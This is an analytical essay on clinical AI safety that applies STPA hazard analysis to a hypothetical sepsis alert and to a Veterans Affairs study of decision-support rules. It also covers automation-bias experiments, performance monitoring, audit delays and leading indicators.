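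They claim that their top-down reasoning ensures that the scenarios cover the full range of relevant failures in human–AI interaction. This seems too strong, and they also say that no hazard analysis can guarantee completeness. The prompts they list for finding scenarios concern failures of the controller, flawed algorithms, unsafe inputs and inadequate process models. These all help explain why a controller makes an unsafe decision, but none covers what could go wrong after a sound one. For example, a clinician might correctly reject the software's diagnosis, but the record system might keep displaying it to the next doctor.

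The study turns its findings into six design guidelines:

1. Make explanations clear and clinically relevant.
2. Show the system's status and how confident it is.
3. Let clinicians ask for further explanation.
4. Encourage an appropriate level of trust, so that clinicians neither accept nor dismiss the output without thought.
5. Keep different explanations consistent, and point out where they disagree.
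6. Limit the mental effort that the interface demands.

Because each guideline addresses particular UCAs, a designer can see what a feature is for. For example, a reminder to verify the diagnosis addresses a clinician's failure to check the output. However, the summary table that links guidelines to UCAs covers all but the first of the 12.

Hagiwara and colleagues also built a prototype interface that shows a confidence score, a score for agreement between explanation methods, prompts for reflection, and a summary written by a large language model. They acknowledge that clinicians might rely too heavily on the summary, which would recreate the problem it is meant to solve.

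### What the agreement scores measure

In an experiment, Hagiwara and colleagues tested whether different methods of explaining the same diagnosis agree. They compared two pairs of methods, using 40 test images of moles and melanomas and AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 that is far older than the models a new product would use.

The methods in one pair, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, each produce a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the diagnosis. The researchers converted each map into a marked region and divided the area that both methods marked by the area that at least one of them marked:

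overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical regions score 1 and separate regions score 0. The mean was 0.13, so the methods mostly pointed to different parts of the image.

The other two methods, TCAV and SHAP, estimate how much each of a set of visual concepts contributed to the diagnosis. Each gives one number per concept, and the researchers compared the two lists of numbers using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists are proportional. The mean similarity was 0.70, but the variance was 0.15 (a standard deviation of about 0.39), so agreement differed greatly between images.

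These two averages are on different scales, so they don't show that concept-based explanations are better than heat maps. The study also gives no figure for chance agreement. Two unrelated heat maps that each marked a random 23% of the image would also have an overlap of about 0.13.

Hagiwara and colleagues propose to warn clinicians when agreement is low, which they define as 0.4 or less. Agreement between the heat maps had a mean of 0.13 and a variance of 0.01, so at least four in five images fell below that level. In their example, the software labels an unusual mole as melanoma with high confidence, but the heat maps' agreement score is only 0.363. That score is supposed to prompt the clinician to look again, yet it is nearly three times the average. A warning at this level would appear so often that clinicians would probably learn to ignore it, as nurses do with frequent false alarms.

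No clinicians took part in the experiment, and the clinician who looks again at the unusual mole is hypothetical. The study therefore provides no evidence that agreement scores change anyone's decisions or that the six guidelines make diagnosis safer. It also does not report whether the software was wrong more often when the explanations disagreed, which one would need to know before using disagreement as a warning. Hagiwara and colleagues accept that several methods can agree while reflecting the same mistake by the model, and that methods can disagree when the diagnosis is correct. They plan to test the interface with clinicians in future work.

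### Experiments with wrong AI advice

In the study's account of automation bias, clinicians may accept a diagnosis without question when they have no information about how reliable it is. Researchers can test parts of this account in experiments by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest. According to the review, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

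| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These large effects support Hagiwara and colleagues' decision to take over-reliance seriously. They are also a good argument against "human error" as an explanation, because a hospital can't solve the problem by finding more careful radiologists when even very experienced ones get more than half of such cases wrong. The first ten mammograms gave every reader a reason to trust the product, and analysts using Harrington's model look for this kind of belief formation.

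The experiment compares right advice with wrong advice, so part of each gap may reflect help from the right advice rather than harm from the wrong advice. Of the last 40 suggestions, 30% were wrong, and readers might behave differently with a product that is wrong more or less often.

A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals helps fill in the missing baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that wrong AI recommendations reduced participants' accuracy significantly below what they achieved without recommendations. Correct recommendations made an accurate decision ten times as likely, though this figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less. The hospital should weigh this benefit, because telling clinicians to ignore the software would avoid the harm from wrong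 advice but also lose the help from correct advice.

Neither experiment shows that the proposed guidelines would work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Two of the six guidelines rely on clearer and more plentiful explanations, and this finding counts against that approach. It is less relevant to the agreement score, which warns clinicians about the explanations instead of adding another one. The same review finds that people defer to the software more when its output is harder to check. A hospital might therefore do better to put the patient's latest results next to the recommendation, so a doctor can check it in seconds.

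The team shouldn't use the mammogram figures to estimate the effect of a silent sepsis alert, which could be larger or smaller than the effect of a wrong suggestion. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. The radiologists always had a suggestion to compare with the image, but the doctor in UCA-9 has none and may not be thinking about the alert at all.

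A closer experiment would give two groups of doctors the same simulated patients, some of them septic. One group would have a sepsis alert that misses some of the septic patients, and the other would have no alert. If the group with the alert treated fewer of the missed patients in time, the difference would be the harm caused by relying on the alert's silence. The hospital could run a small version during its regular simulation training, which would also show doctors that the alert misses patients.

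## Monitoring and audit as feedback

The doctor who put off seeing a septic woman at 3 a.m. believed that the alert caught nearly every case. Someone could have corrected that belief by counting the cases it missed and telling him. A measurement protects patients only if it reaches a controller with the authority to act, arrives in time and changes what that controller believes.

A hospital can fail on any of these conditions. In the constructed hospital, nurses report false alarms to the IT help desk, which can't change the threshold. A figure for missed cases can take months to reach the committee. The committee can also receive a poor figure, attribute it to an unusual month and keep believing that the alert works. Leveson and Thomas warn about this "defensive avoidance", in which people explain away a warning because it is stressful or conflicts with another goal.

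### Monitoring the alert and auditing its overseers

Monitoring is frequent measurement of how a tool performs in use. It mainly provides the feedback that the committee needs on the alert. Audit is a periodic examination by someone independent of the people who run the tool. The board needs it mainly as feedback on the controls, including the monitoring and the committee's own decisions.

Suppose the committee has received three bad reports and discussed none of them. An auditor who compared the reports with the minutes would find this, but more accurate monitoring would not. She could also trace a single bad figure, noting when the monitoring team calculated it, when the committee saw it and when anything changed on the wards. Or she could run a drill by giving the monitoring team test data with a known fall in sensitivity and timing the committee's response. An annual audit cannot replace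 monitoring, because the alert could perform badly for most of a year before she checked it.

The monitoring team and the auditor also make decisions that can be unsafe. The monitoring team chooses which charts reviewers read, how they define sepsis, and when extra checks start and stop. The auditor can't change the alert, but suppose the board lets her demand written replies and decide when to close a finding. The STPA team adds five UCAs.

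| Controller | Unsafe control action | Type |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring team** | UCA-10: The monitoring team does not order a chart review on a ward when the vendor has changed the software since the last review. [H-4] | Not provided |
| **Monitoring team** | UCA-11: The monitoring team changes the definition of sepsis when the committee's limit still depends on the old definition. [H-4] | Provided |
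| **Monitoring team** | UCA-12: The monitoring team ends extra checks on a ward before it has enough cases to detect a fall below the limit. [H-4] | Stopped too soon |
| **Auditor** | UCA-13: The auditor does not demand a written reply when the committee has left the alert running below the limit. [H-4] | Not provided |
| **Auditor** | UCA-14: The auditor closes a finding when the committee has rewritten a procedure but the wards do not follow it. [H-4] | Provided |

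A late monitoring report is not in the table because it is feedback, which the team examines in the fourth step.

### What a delay costs

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 sepsis cases a year, or about 83 a month, and the committee's minimum sensitivity is 70%. The alert has been catching 80% of cases. Then the laboratory changes how it reports some results, and the alert catches only 65%. It now misses about 29 cases a month instead of about 17.

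The committee finds out slowly:

1. The monitoring team collects a month of data.
2. Reviewers take two months to read the charts and decide which patients had sepsis.
3. The figure waits up to three months for the committee's next quarterly meeting.

The cost is the number of cases a month, times the fall in sensitivity, times the delay in months:

extra missed cases = 83.3 × 0.15 × 6 ≈ 75

Nurses and doctors will recognise many of the 75 patients without the alert, so this is not a count of deaths. Six months is the longest delay if everyone keeps to the timetable. If the figure is equally likely to be ready at any point between meetings, the delay averages four and a half months and the number of cases averages about 56.

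The calculation helps the hospital decide what to fix. If the chair could call a meeting as soon as a figure fell below the limit, the delay would drop to three months and the number of cases affected to about 37. Cutting chart review to two weeks as well would lower that number to about 19. A better dashboard would not reduce it if the committee still met quarterly.

Software can shorten chart review by labeling the cases. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic if the record showed a body fluid culture, at least two doses of antibiotics and a worsening score for organ function, all within set times. Such rules are fast but do not always agree with a doctor's review of the chart. Monitoring can also track an earlier outcome. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a 2022 paper on monitoring, gives the example of a model that predicts 30-day survival. Checking its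 predictions against 5-day survival would give earlier warning of a problem.

Joyce and colleagues recommend setting thresholds before launch, together with a plan for what to do when a tool crosses one. The plan for the sepsis alert can't simply be to switch it off, because that is unsafe on a ward that isn't ready to screen by hand. The plan also needs a rule for large falls that stay above the threshold, such as a drop from 80% to 65% when the threshold is 60%.

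### Falls that small numbers hide

A monthly figure varies by chance even when the alert hasn't changed. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a sensitivity of 80% and 83 cases, it is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 83) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points

About 95% of monthly figures would therefore fall between 71% and 89%. If the true sensitivity dropped to 65%, roughly nine in ten monthly figures would fall below that range, so one month of data is usually enough to detect a drop of this size across the whole hospital.

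One month of data is not enough to show that an alert has gone from catching 80% of cases to 65% in a small group of patients. With 8 cases a month, the standard error is about 14 points, nearly as large as the fall. An alert that still caught 80% of the group's cases would catch five or fewer of the eight in one month out of five. An alert that had dropped to 65% would catch six or more in about 43% of months, which would look normal. If only this group were affected, the hospital-wide figure would fall by 1.4 points, while the alert would miss about 14 more of the group's cases each year.

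Groups this small are realistic. At the University of Michigan, Wong and colleagues recorded 32 encounters with sepsis among Asian patients in four months, or 8 a month. Their fairness audit found no major differences in performance that they could attribute to age, sex, race or ethnicity alone, but a moderately lower sensitivity could still go undetected in a group with 32 cases.

The monitoring team could combine about ten months of the group's data to match the precision of one hospital-wide month, but that would mean a ten-month delay. Pooling data across hospitals is faster. Joyce and colleagues describe a registry in which the American College of Radiology combines outcome data on certain AI tools from many organisations, which lets it spot trends sooner than any one of them could. The committee could also have a clinician review every missed case in a small group, since even one case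 can reveal a cause that isn't visible in a percentage.

Checking more groups also produces more false warnings. If the team checks 20 groups each month and each has a 2.5% chance of a false warning, the committee will get one false warning every two months on average and may start to dismiss warnings. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, recommends choosing the groups and a minimum performance for each in advance. Only one of the studies it covers reported results by group in the way it recommends, and none had set a minimum beforehand.

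### Figures that the alert itself distorts

An effective alert changes the patient outcomes that the hospital uses to score it. Suppose 100 patients would develop organ failure without the alert. The alert flags 80 of them, and early treatment prevents organ failure in 40 of those. Sixty patients still develop it, of whom the alert flagged 40, so its measured sensitivity is 40/60, or 67%, although its true sensitivity is 80%. A committee that trusted the measured figure might suspend the alert, even though the figure is lower only because early treatment prevented organ failure in some of the flagged patients.

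Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect. When a model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, its measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of the true value, although the model itself had not changed. Their preprint proposes a correction, which in simplified form is:

true sensitivity = 1 − unflagged cases / (observed cases + prevented cases)

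In the example, this gives 1 − 20 / (60 + 40) = 80%. Nobody can observe the prevented cases, so Ansari and colleagues estimate them from how well the treatment works and how much more often patients receive it after the launch. The method recovered the true values in their simulations. In a hospital, however, it requires data on every factor that affects both treatment and outcome, and no test can confirm that none is missing.

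The method also fits a sepsis alert poorly. It handles one prediction per patient, whereas Epic's model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. The method also assumes that the model influences clinicians only when it raises an alert, but the absence of an alert influenced the doctor at 3 a.m.

The distortion can also make the software look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both for a patient who doesn't have sepsis, and the software may then record the false alarm as a success. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, but they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model went live, which suggests that the effect was small.

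The same rule leaves out patients with sepsis whom nobody treats. If no alert fires and the doctor doesn't recognise a patient's sepsis, the patient does not count as a missed case, so the measured sensitivity is too high. The committee most needs to know about these patients, and reviewing the charts of a sample of patients who died or went to intensive care unexpectedly would find some of them.

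The hospital could avoid much of the distortion by hiding the alert for randomly chosen patients and measuring its accuracy on them. Ansari and colleagues point out that this is ethically problematic because hiding a tool once clinicians rely on it may put patients at risk. Running a new version silently before it goes live is easier to justify.

### The Epic Sepsis Model since 2021

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a study of the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, covering 38,455 hospitalisations. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, which means that the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only 12% of its alerts were correct. According to the review, clinicians had not noticed the poor performance because they saw alerts one patient at a time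 and could not judge how the model did across a population.

Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* adds that the model identified just 7% of the sepsis patients it could have helped most, those who had not received timely antibiotics.

Epic objected that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients, had defined sepsis differently and had overlooked two published studies. The first objection has some force, but if a model works well only after local calibration, a hospital can't know whether it works there without measuring its own results. Pew Charitable Trusts note that the tool did not need FDA review before use, and that nobody had to report to a central body if it contributed to poor care.

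Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, a 2026 study, the new model is trained on local data. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, it had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. But in August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original. Four years after the Michigan study, the people in charge at those organisations either had not heard of its findings or had not been persuaded to switch.

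The second version gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the newer results from Wong and colleagues exclude patients who became septic in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If those cases count as missed, a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of all cases. Some of the excluded patients may have been obviously ill on arrival and not needed an alert, but the committee should know whether the figure it sees includes them.

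### What hospitals measure now

Chang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals testing all or most of their predictive models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, while the share testing them for bias rose from 44% to 57%. The survey first covered monitoring after launch in 2024, so it has no earlier figure for comparison. Two-thirds of hospitals named a dedicated AI committee or task force among those accountable for evaluation.

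These results are encouraging, but they do not show whether monitoring works as feedback. A hospital could report that it monitors its models whether it calculates a figure once a year and files it or has a committee that acts on new figures within a week. It would be more useful to ask hospitals who received the last bad result, how long it took to reach them and what they did.

Templates can have the same gap. The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) lists measures for sepsis models. For each measure in the pre-deployment part, it has headings for how often to monitor the measure, who is responsible and when to notify others of a change, but the entries under these headings are blank. Leaving room for local choices is reasonable because hospitals differ, but a hospital that copied the list without filling in the blanks would have many measurements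 and no assurance that anyone would act on them.

### Reports from staff and reports to regulators

Hospitals also rely on staff to report problems. Joyce and colleagues give several reasons why staff miss or misattribute events involving AI. Users may not know that a tool is part of their work, software updates can change its risks, and patients rarely see it. Duke Health, a North Carolina health system, has added an AI flag to its ordinary safety reporting form. When someone flags an event, a clinician who understands AI joins the review. Duke also tracks the frequency and severity of problems with each tool.

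Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors centre at MedStar Health, another US health system, is sceptical of relying on such reports. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), he calls MedStar's own reporting mechanism "a weak solution" because staff may blame something other than the AI. He also describes simulations in which 75% of physicians missed an error in the AI drafts they used to reply to patients. Because staff can't report errors they don't notice, MedStar is developing regular tests of its AI tools.

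Staff reports are an especially poor way to detect a fall in sensitivity. Suppose staff in the constructed hospital report one missed sepsis case in ten. If missed cases rose from 17 to 29 a month, reports would rise from about two to about three, and nobody would notice. Even an alert with the promised sensitivity misses 17 cases a month, so a single missed case isn't evidence of a fault. Reports are more useful for finding problems that one case can reveal, such as an alert that appears on the wrong patient's record.

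The regulator is further from the ward. An adverse event report is feedback to the regulator, and a recall is an action that corrects a product or removes it from use. The regulator hears about a harmful miss only if staff notice the harm and connect it with the alert, and the hospital or vendor reports it. If each of these three steps happened half the time, the regulator would hear about one case in eight. It might hear about none if the tool fell outside device law.

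A low number of adverse event reports or recalls is therefore weak evidence that a clinical AI tool is safe. To detect a fall in sensitivity, the regulator needs to know how many septic patients the alert caught as well as how many it missed. The EU AI Act's requirement that vendors collect performance data could help once it applies.

### Leading indicators

All of these measurements come after the alert has started to perform badly. Leveson and Thomas propose looking for earlier warnings in the assumptions that the system's safety depends on. They define a *leading indicator* as a warning sign that an assumption is broken, dangerously weak or becoming less valid. The idea comes from assumption-based planning, which the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army in the late 1980s.

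The collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 shows why the assumptions behind a system's safety need to be checked during operation. Safety depended on an onboard collision-avoidance system, whose designers had assumed that pilots would follow its instructions even if air traffic control contradicted them. The wider system also assumed that airlines would train pilots to do this and that two controllers would be on duty. The airline involved had not given this training for a long time, and the control centre had been leaving only one controller on duty at night. Anyone who had checked either assumption could have seen the danger before the collision.

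STPA provides many of the assumptions to check, because each UCA and loss scenario depends on some. Leveson and Thomas advise recording how and when to check each one, and what to do if it is false. Agreeing on the action beforehand makes it harder to explain a warning away. The team in the example starts with five:

| Assumption | Check | When | Action if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alert is running the version the committee tested. | Compare version numbers automatically | Daily | Restore the tested version |
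| New patients have a blood count within an hour. | Compare arrival and laboratory times | Weekly | Screen new patients by hand until the count is ready |
| Nurses can start screening by hand at once. | Hold a timed rehearsal | Every three months | Add trained staff and repeat the rehearsal |
| Doctors do not treat a silent alert as evidence against sepsis. | Use simulated patients | When new doctors start | Show doctors how many cases the alert misses, then retest |
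| The laboratory's results have the format the software expects. | Run test records through the software | Before any laboratory change | Delay the change until the vendor has adapted the software |

The last check depends on what Leveson and Thomas call a *signpost*, an event that triggers a check. In the delay calculation, a change in laboratory reporting led to about 75 extra missed cases before the committee acted. Testing the change beforehand could have prevented all of them, without chart review or a large sample.

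Leveson and Thomas also distinguish *shaping actions*, which keep an assumption true, from *hedging actions*, which prepare for it to fail. The hospital takes a shaping action when it blocks any version that the committee hasn't accepted, and a hedging action when it keeps nurses ready to screen by hand. It doesn't need to check an assumption as often if it can enforce that assumption through design.

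This approach can't detect the failure of an assumption that nobody wrote down, so the hospital still needs to measure outcomes. The evidence for it is also limited. Leveson and Thomas support it mainly with accidents in which the broken assumption is obvious in hindsight. These cases don't show how often the same checks would raise false warnings, or whether managers would act on the true ones.

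### The medical algorithmic audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) proposed a different way to look for problems before they harm patients. An auditor works through the errors that an AI system could make in a particular clinical task, then tests for them in three main ways. The auditor looks for patterns in the system's mistakes (exploratory error analysis), compares its performance between groups of patients (subgroup testing) and tries to make it fail (adversarial testing).

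*Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022), a journal editorial reposted by the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, describes a related audit of software that detects hip fractures on X-rays. The audit reportedly found that sensitivity fell at the threshold chosen in advance, and it identified "failure modes", conditions in which the software failed repeatedly. Because the audit took place before clinical use, these problems were found before they could injure patients.

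Such an audit mainly provides feedback on the tool, whereas the board's auditor in the example examines the people who control it. Algorithmic audits and STPA complement each other. An STPA team can work out that a doctor might trust a silent alert, but it needs tests of the model, such as an algorithmic audit, to learn which patients the model tends to miss. Somebody still has to act on the results. In the University of Birmingham's *AI in health*, Liu says that health staff can use the findings to improve a tool or even withdraw it. With STPA, the hospital would also specify who makes that decision, how soon, and what nurses do once the tool is gone.

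Some evidence suggests that audit results can influence decisions. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, a 2022 paper on models for advance care planning, reports that 90% of the decision makers in its study felt that information such as performance by subgroup had affected whether they would turn a model on. They were describing a decision before launch, and withdrawing a tool that staff already depend on may be harder.

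Liu and colleagues want users and developers to share responsibility for audits. Sharing it makes sense for testing the model, because the vendor knows how the model works and the hospital knows its patients. But it also makes the audit less independent, and the paper on advance care planning warns that internal audits may lack objectivity too. The hospital in the example could test the alert jointly with the vendor and have the board's auditor choose some of the test cases. The auditor should examine the committee's response without the vendor or the committee taking part, since both have an interest in concluding that the alert is under control.

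## The Veterans Affairs study of clinical decision support

The hospital with the sepsis alert is invented, so it can't show what an STPA finds in a real organisation. In September 2025 Thomas and colleagues at MIT, supported by the company Synensys, completed an STPA of the clinical decision support software at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The software uses fixed rules, not machine learning. One rule might show an alert when a doctor orders two drugs that interact badly.

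The VA runs 170 inpatient facilities and more than 1,300 outpatient ones. It has two electronic record systems. The study covers decision support in Oracle's Millennium, the one the department is introducing site by site.

Thomas and colleagues justify the study partly with a 2016 survey of chief medical information officers by Adam Wright and colleagues. By their account, 93% of respondents said their organisation had had at least one decision support malfunction. They give 83% for malfunctions found during patient care and 31% for those found in routine testing, so respondents could presumably choose more than one answer. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, an article on the legal response to flawed decision support, quotes the survey's conclusion that existing checks are "inadequate to detect CDSS malfunctions before they reach users".

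The 93% figure is less alarming than it looks, because one fault is enough to count an organisation with thousands of rules, and the figure does not measure how many patients were harmed. But the faults are real, and *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases from various organisations, some with false alerts and some with missing ones. A common cause was a rule that included routes by which a drug does not reach the whole body, as with some skin creams.

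### What the study analysed and what it only drew

A clinician who wants a new rule asks a clinical council, a group of clinicians from one specialty. If the council agrees, it passes the request on. The health IT team decides whether the rule is technically feasible and writes it. The decision support software then runs the rule and alerts clinicians.

Above these controllers, the diagram shows the software vendor, the administrators of each facility and of the wider network, insurers, standards bodies and regulators. One of the study's authors labels the arrows on an earlier version in a talk, *Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (Kim, 2025). For example, regulators send down regulations and certification requirements and receive compliance reports and audits.

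Thomas and colleagues looked for unsafe control actions by the health IT team, the decision support software, clinicians and clinical councils. They included the vendor, administrators and regulators in their diagram but did not analyse their decisions, because the research contract left too little time. The study therefore lists no unsafe control actions such as "The vendor does not tell the VA about a new version when the VA is running an older one". Poor communication by the vendor is nevertheless among its main findings.

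The study treats the software as a controller, whereas the sepsis alert is only feedback. This is reasonable because the VA's software can block an order, not just advise the nurse or doctor.

Many of the causes the researchers describe came from interviews with experts. They do not report how many people they interviewed, or whether any worked for the vendor. Their appendix lists about 120 UCAs, and they developed loss scenarios for 13 of them. The appendix has scenarios for only 20 of the 52 possible combinations of these 13 UCAs with Thomas's four scenario classes, and no UCA has scenarios in all four. Thomas and colleagues say that neither the list of UCAs nor the list of scenarios is exhaustive.

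### Three unsafe control actions and their causes

**The health IT team does not fix a broken rule.** In the scenario, the team doesn't know about the fault because nobody has filed a ticket. Filing one is voluntary, and the team has no systematic way to find broken rules before they affect patients.

Tickets are especially poor at revealing rules that have stopped producing alerts. In her talk, Kim considers a rule that prompts a lab test for patients on a certain drug. If the record system's internal code for the drug changes and nobody updates the rule, the alert stops appearing. The IT team may take the silence to mean that the rule is working, or may believe that another group has already updated it. Clinicians are unlikely to report a missing alert they had no reason to expect.

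**The health IT team pulls an audit report too late after a rule has stopped firing as intended.** The detailed logs last only 30 days. If a rule breaks in March and a doctor reports it in May, the team has to diagnose the problem without a record of what the rule was doing when the fault began. Investigating tickets faster would not help, because the doctor's ticket arrived after the logs were gone.

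**The health IT team does not install a vendor's rule when the vendor has released a newer version.** In the scenario, the team knows about the release, but installing it requires other software packages. The team also can't adapt the vendor's rule to local workflows, so a later change to order names or codes could easily break it.

Elsewhere in the study, Thomas and colleagues also attribute the delay to the vendor not reliably telling the VA about new versions. The VA is several versions behind on some rules. A better notification system would help a team that hasn't heard of a release, but not one that can't install it. The appendix includes only the installation problem. If the researchers had written a scenario for each class, the missing notice would have appeared there as an unsafe feedback path.

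The team often writes extra rules to fill gaps in the vendor's. This solves the immediate problem but increases the number of rules, and the vendor's next update may conflict with the added ones.

### Four thousand rules and a misleading percentage

Three or four people manage about 4,000 rules, roughly a third of which come from the vendor. Reviewing every rule for one hour a year would take each person 1,000 to 1,333 hours, or roughly half to two-thirds of a full-time year, on top of writing new rules, answering tickets and carrying out federal mandates.

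Clinicians also override about 90% of alerts, according to the VA's figures. This rate is weaker evidence that most alerts are useless than it seems, because it includes purely informational alerts that offer only an "OK" button. A clinician who reads such an alert and closes it is counted as overriding it.

The override rate for the remaining alerts depends on how many have only an "OK" button. If *s* is their share of all alerts, the rate for the rest is:

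(0.9 − *s*) / (1 − *s*)

Thomas and colleagues do not report what share of alerts have only an "OK" button, so the 90% override figure doesn't measure how often clinicians reject advice they could have accepted. If the share is 50%, clinicians override 80% of the other alerts, but if it is 80%, they override only 50%. The VA needs to separate the two kinds of alert before it uses the figure to decide which rules to remove.

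There are other reasons to think that clinicians see too many unhelpful alerts. In one scenario, a warning about a dangerous drug interaction may look the same as a minor one. In another, clinicians have to sign off on impossible tasks to reach the next screen, and they lose trust in the system. Clinicians may also trust the software too much. For example, it may check a new drug only against drugs already in the record and miss an interaction between two drugs in the same order.

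### Seven systemic factors and five recommendations

Thomas and colleagues group the causes into seven systemic factors:

| Factor | What the study found |
|---|---|
| Unused, delayed and missing feedback | Data on the rules' performance exist, but no group is responsible for evaluating them. Staff record the reasons for a rule at approval but don't link them to the live rule. |
| Reactive management | The IT team learns of faults mainly from voluntary tickets. |
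| Resource constraints | The team is small, and overloaded servers could delay or prevent alerts as more sites join. |
| Inadequate oversight | Neither the vendor nor the VA appears to perform effective hazard analysis, and no government rule appears to require it. The same is true of human factors analysis, which examines how software affects its users' work and errors. |
| Competing priorities | Specialties want different things from the same rule, and the VA shares some rules with the Department of Defense. |
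| Lack of clinical ownership | Nobody has a formal duty to check whether a rule still works or still matches clinical guidelines. Many groups wrongly assume that the IT team does this. |
| Inadequate learning from past events | The IT team gets no structured feedback from root cause analyses, the VA's investigations of harmful events and near misses. |

The "weight update" rule illustrates the competing priorities. It replaces the weight that doctors use to calculate doses with the patient's latest measured weight. Staff on hospital wards value this because doctors often forget to enter the dosing weight and VA nurses aren't allowed to. But cancer specialists want the weight fixed for a course of chemotherapy. The rule works as its writers intended in both settings, but in cancer care a weighing at a routine appointment can change the dosing weight, and staff then have to review the treatment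 plan again by hand.

VA root cause analyses have found some faults in health IT, which qualifies the finding about past events. In a companion paper, Leveson and colleagues write that these analyses are unlikely to identify such faults, and that nobody in the study could remember one that had found a fault in decision support. But *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, which examined VA root cause analyses, describes several IT faults, including inactive radiology codes that did not trigger notifications and a broken printer that failed to print more than 1,000 letters with test results. Not all of these faults involved decision support rules. Still, investigators evidently can find IT faults, so it may be more important to get their findings to the people who maintain the software.

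The study makes five recommendations:

1. Give someone formal responsibility for the rules after launch, in a way that survives staff turnover and reorganisations.
2. Look for problems before they affect patients, by performing hazard and human factors analyses and by watching for changes in guidelines and drug codes.
3. Set up a simple, documented process for the vendor to tell the IT team about changes to its rules.
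4. Give the IT team enough staff to monitor existing rules as well as respond to tickets.
5. Make sure that root cause analyses consider whether a rule contributed to an event or could prevent a similar one.

The case for an owner is strong. The people interviewed consistently described the lack of one as a major problem, and several other recommendations depend on having one. For example, better data on overrides would change little if nobody had to read them.

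Other findings lack a clear remedy. The recommendations include better coordination between sites and working groups, but they don't specify who should decide when wards and cancer specialists disagree about a rule. The study's conclusion mentions keeping logs longer, but this is not one of the five recommendations.

The study also gives an organisation with limited resources little help in choosing what to do first. In her earlier talk, Kim linked each example UCA to hazards, but the final report's list of UCAs has no such links, so a reader can't trace a UCA to patient injury or cost and rank it accordingly.

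Some of the UCAs are also too broad. One is that the IT team "does not accept a rule request when it is actually technically feasible". Rejecting a feasible request would be right if the rule duplicated another or would distract clinicians. The context should include the fact that patients need the rule.

### The proposed safety management system

Leveson and colleagues, whose work the VA partly funded, propose a safety management system that would assign responsibility for safety throughout the department's health service. It has three components: a control structure, a safety information system and a safety culture. They divide the work into four "pillars":

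- **Culture and policy** includes setting out the values that staff should use when safety conflicts with another goal.
- **Controlling hazards** includes hazard analysis and keeping a record of why each safeguard exists.
- **Managing operations** includes training and checking changes before they take effect.
- **Learning from experience** includes investigating events and telling people who report a problem what came of it.

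One person would have overall responsibility for patient safety and report directly to the official who runs the organisation. Leveson and colleagues argue that groups are useful for advice and coordination, but that an individual should be responsible for each decision. They also oppose leaving safety decisions to lower-level managers, who know their own area well but can't see how a decision affects the rest of the system.

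By this standard, the AI safety committee in the sepsis example has a weakness, since no single member is accountable if the committee leaves a poor alert running. The hospital could make the chair responsible for the decision and keep the committee as an adviser.

The safety information system would collect and analyse information and deliver it to the people who need it. It would record every known hazard, including those that staff judged minor, and what they did about each. Someone about to change a rule could then check whether it was there to prevent a particular hazard. The VA could start cheaply by linking each rule to its existing records of why it approved that rule.

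Leveson and colleagues claim that such a system matters more for reducing losses than anything except management's commitment to safety. They cite a 1982 study of six medium-sized and large firms, which is weak evidence for a claim about modern health care. The VA's own problems support the proposal better. For example, staff can't easily find the reasons for rules once the rules are live.

### What carries over to clinical AI

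The need for an owner carries over most directly, because machine learning tools also depend on things that other people change. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* notes that new clinical recommendations, workflows, software releases and policies can all make alerts malfunction. It also notes that similar patterns occur across organisations, so the VA's problems are unlikely to be unique. A sepsis model is exposed to the same changes and to changes in the patients.

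Deleting logs early would harm the oversight of a sepsis model even more. In the constructed hospital, reviewers take two months to read charts and decide which patients had sepsis. If the hospital deleted its alert logs after 30 days, it could not match those patients to the alerts, so the committee could not calculate how many cases the model had missed.

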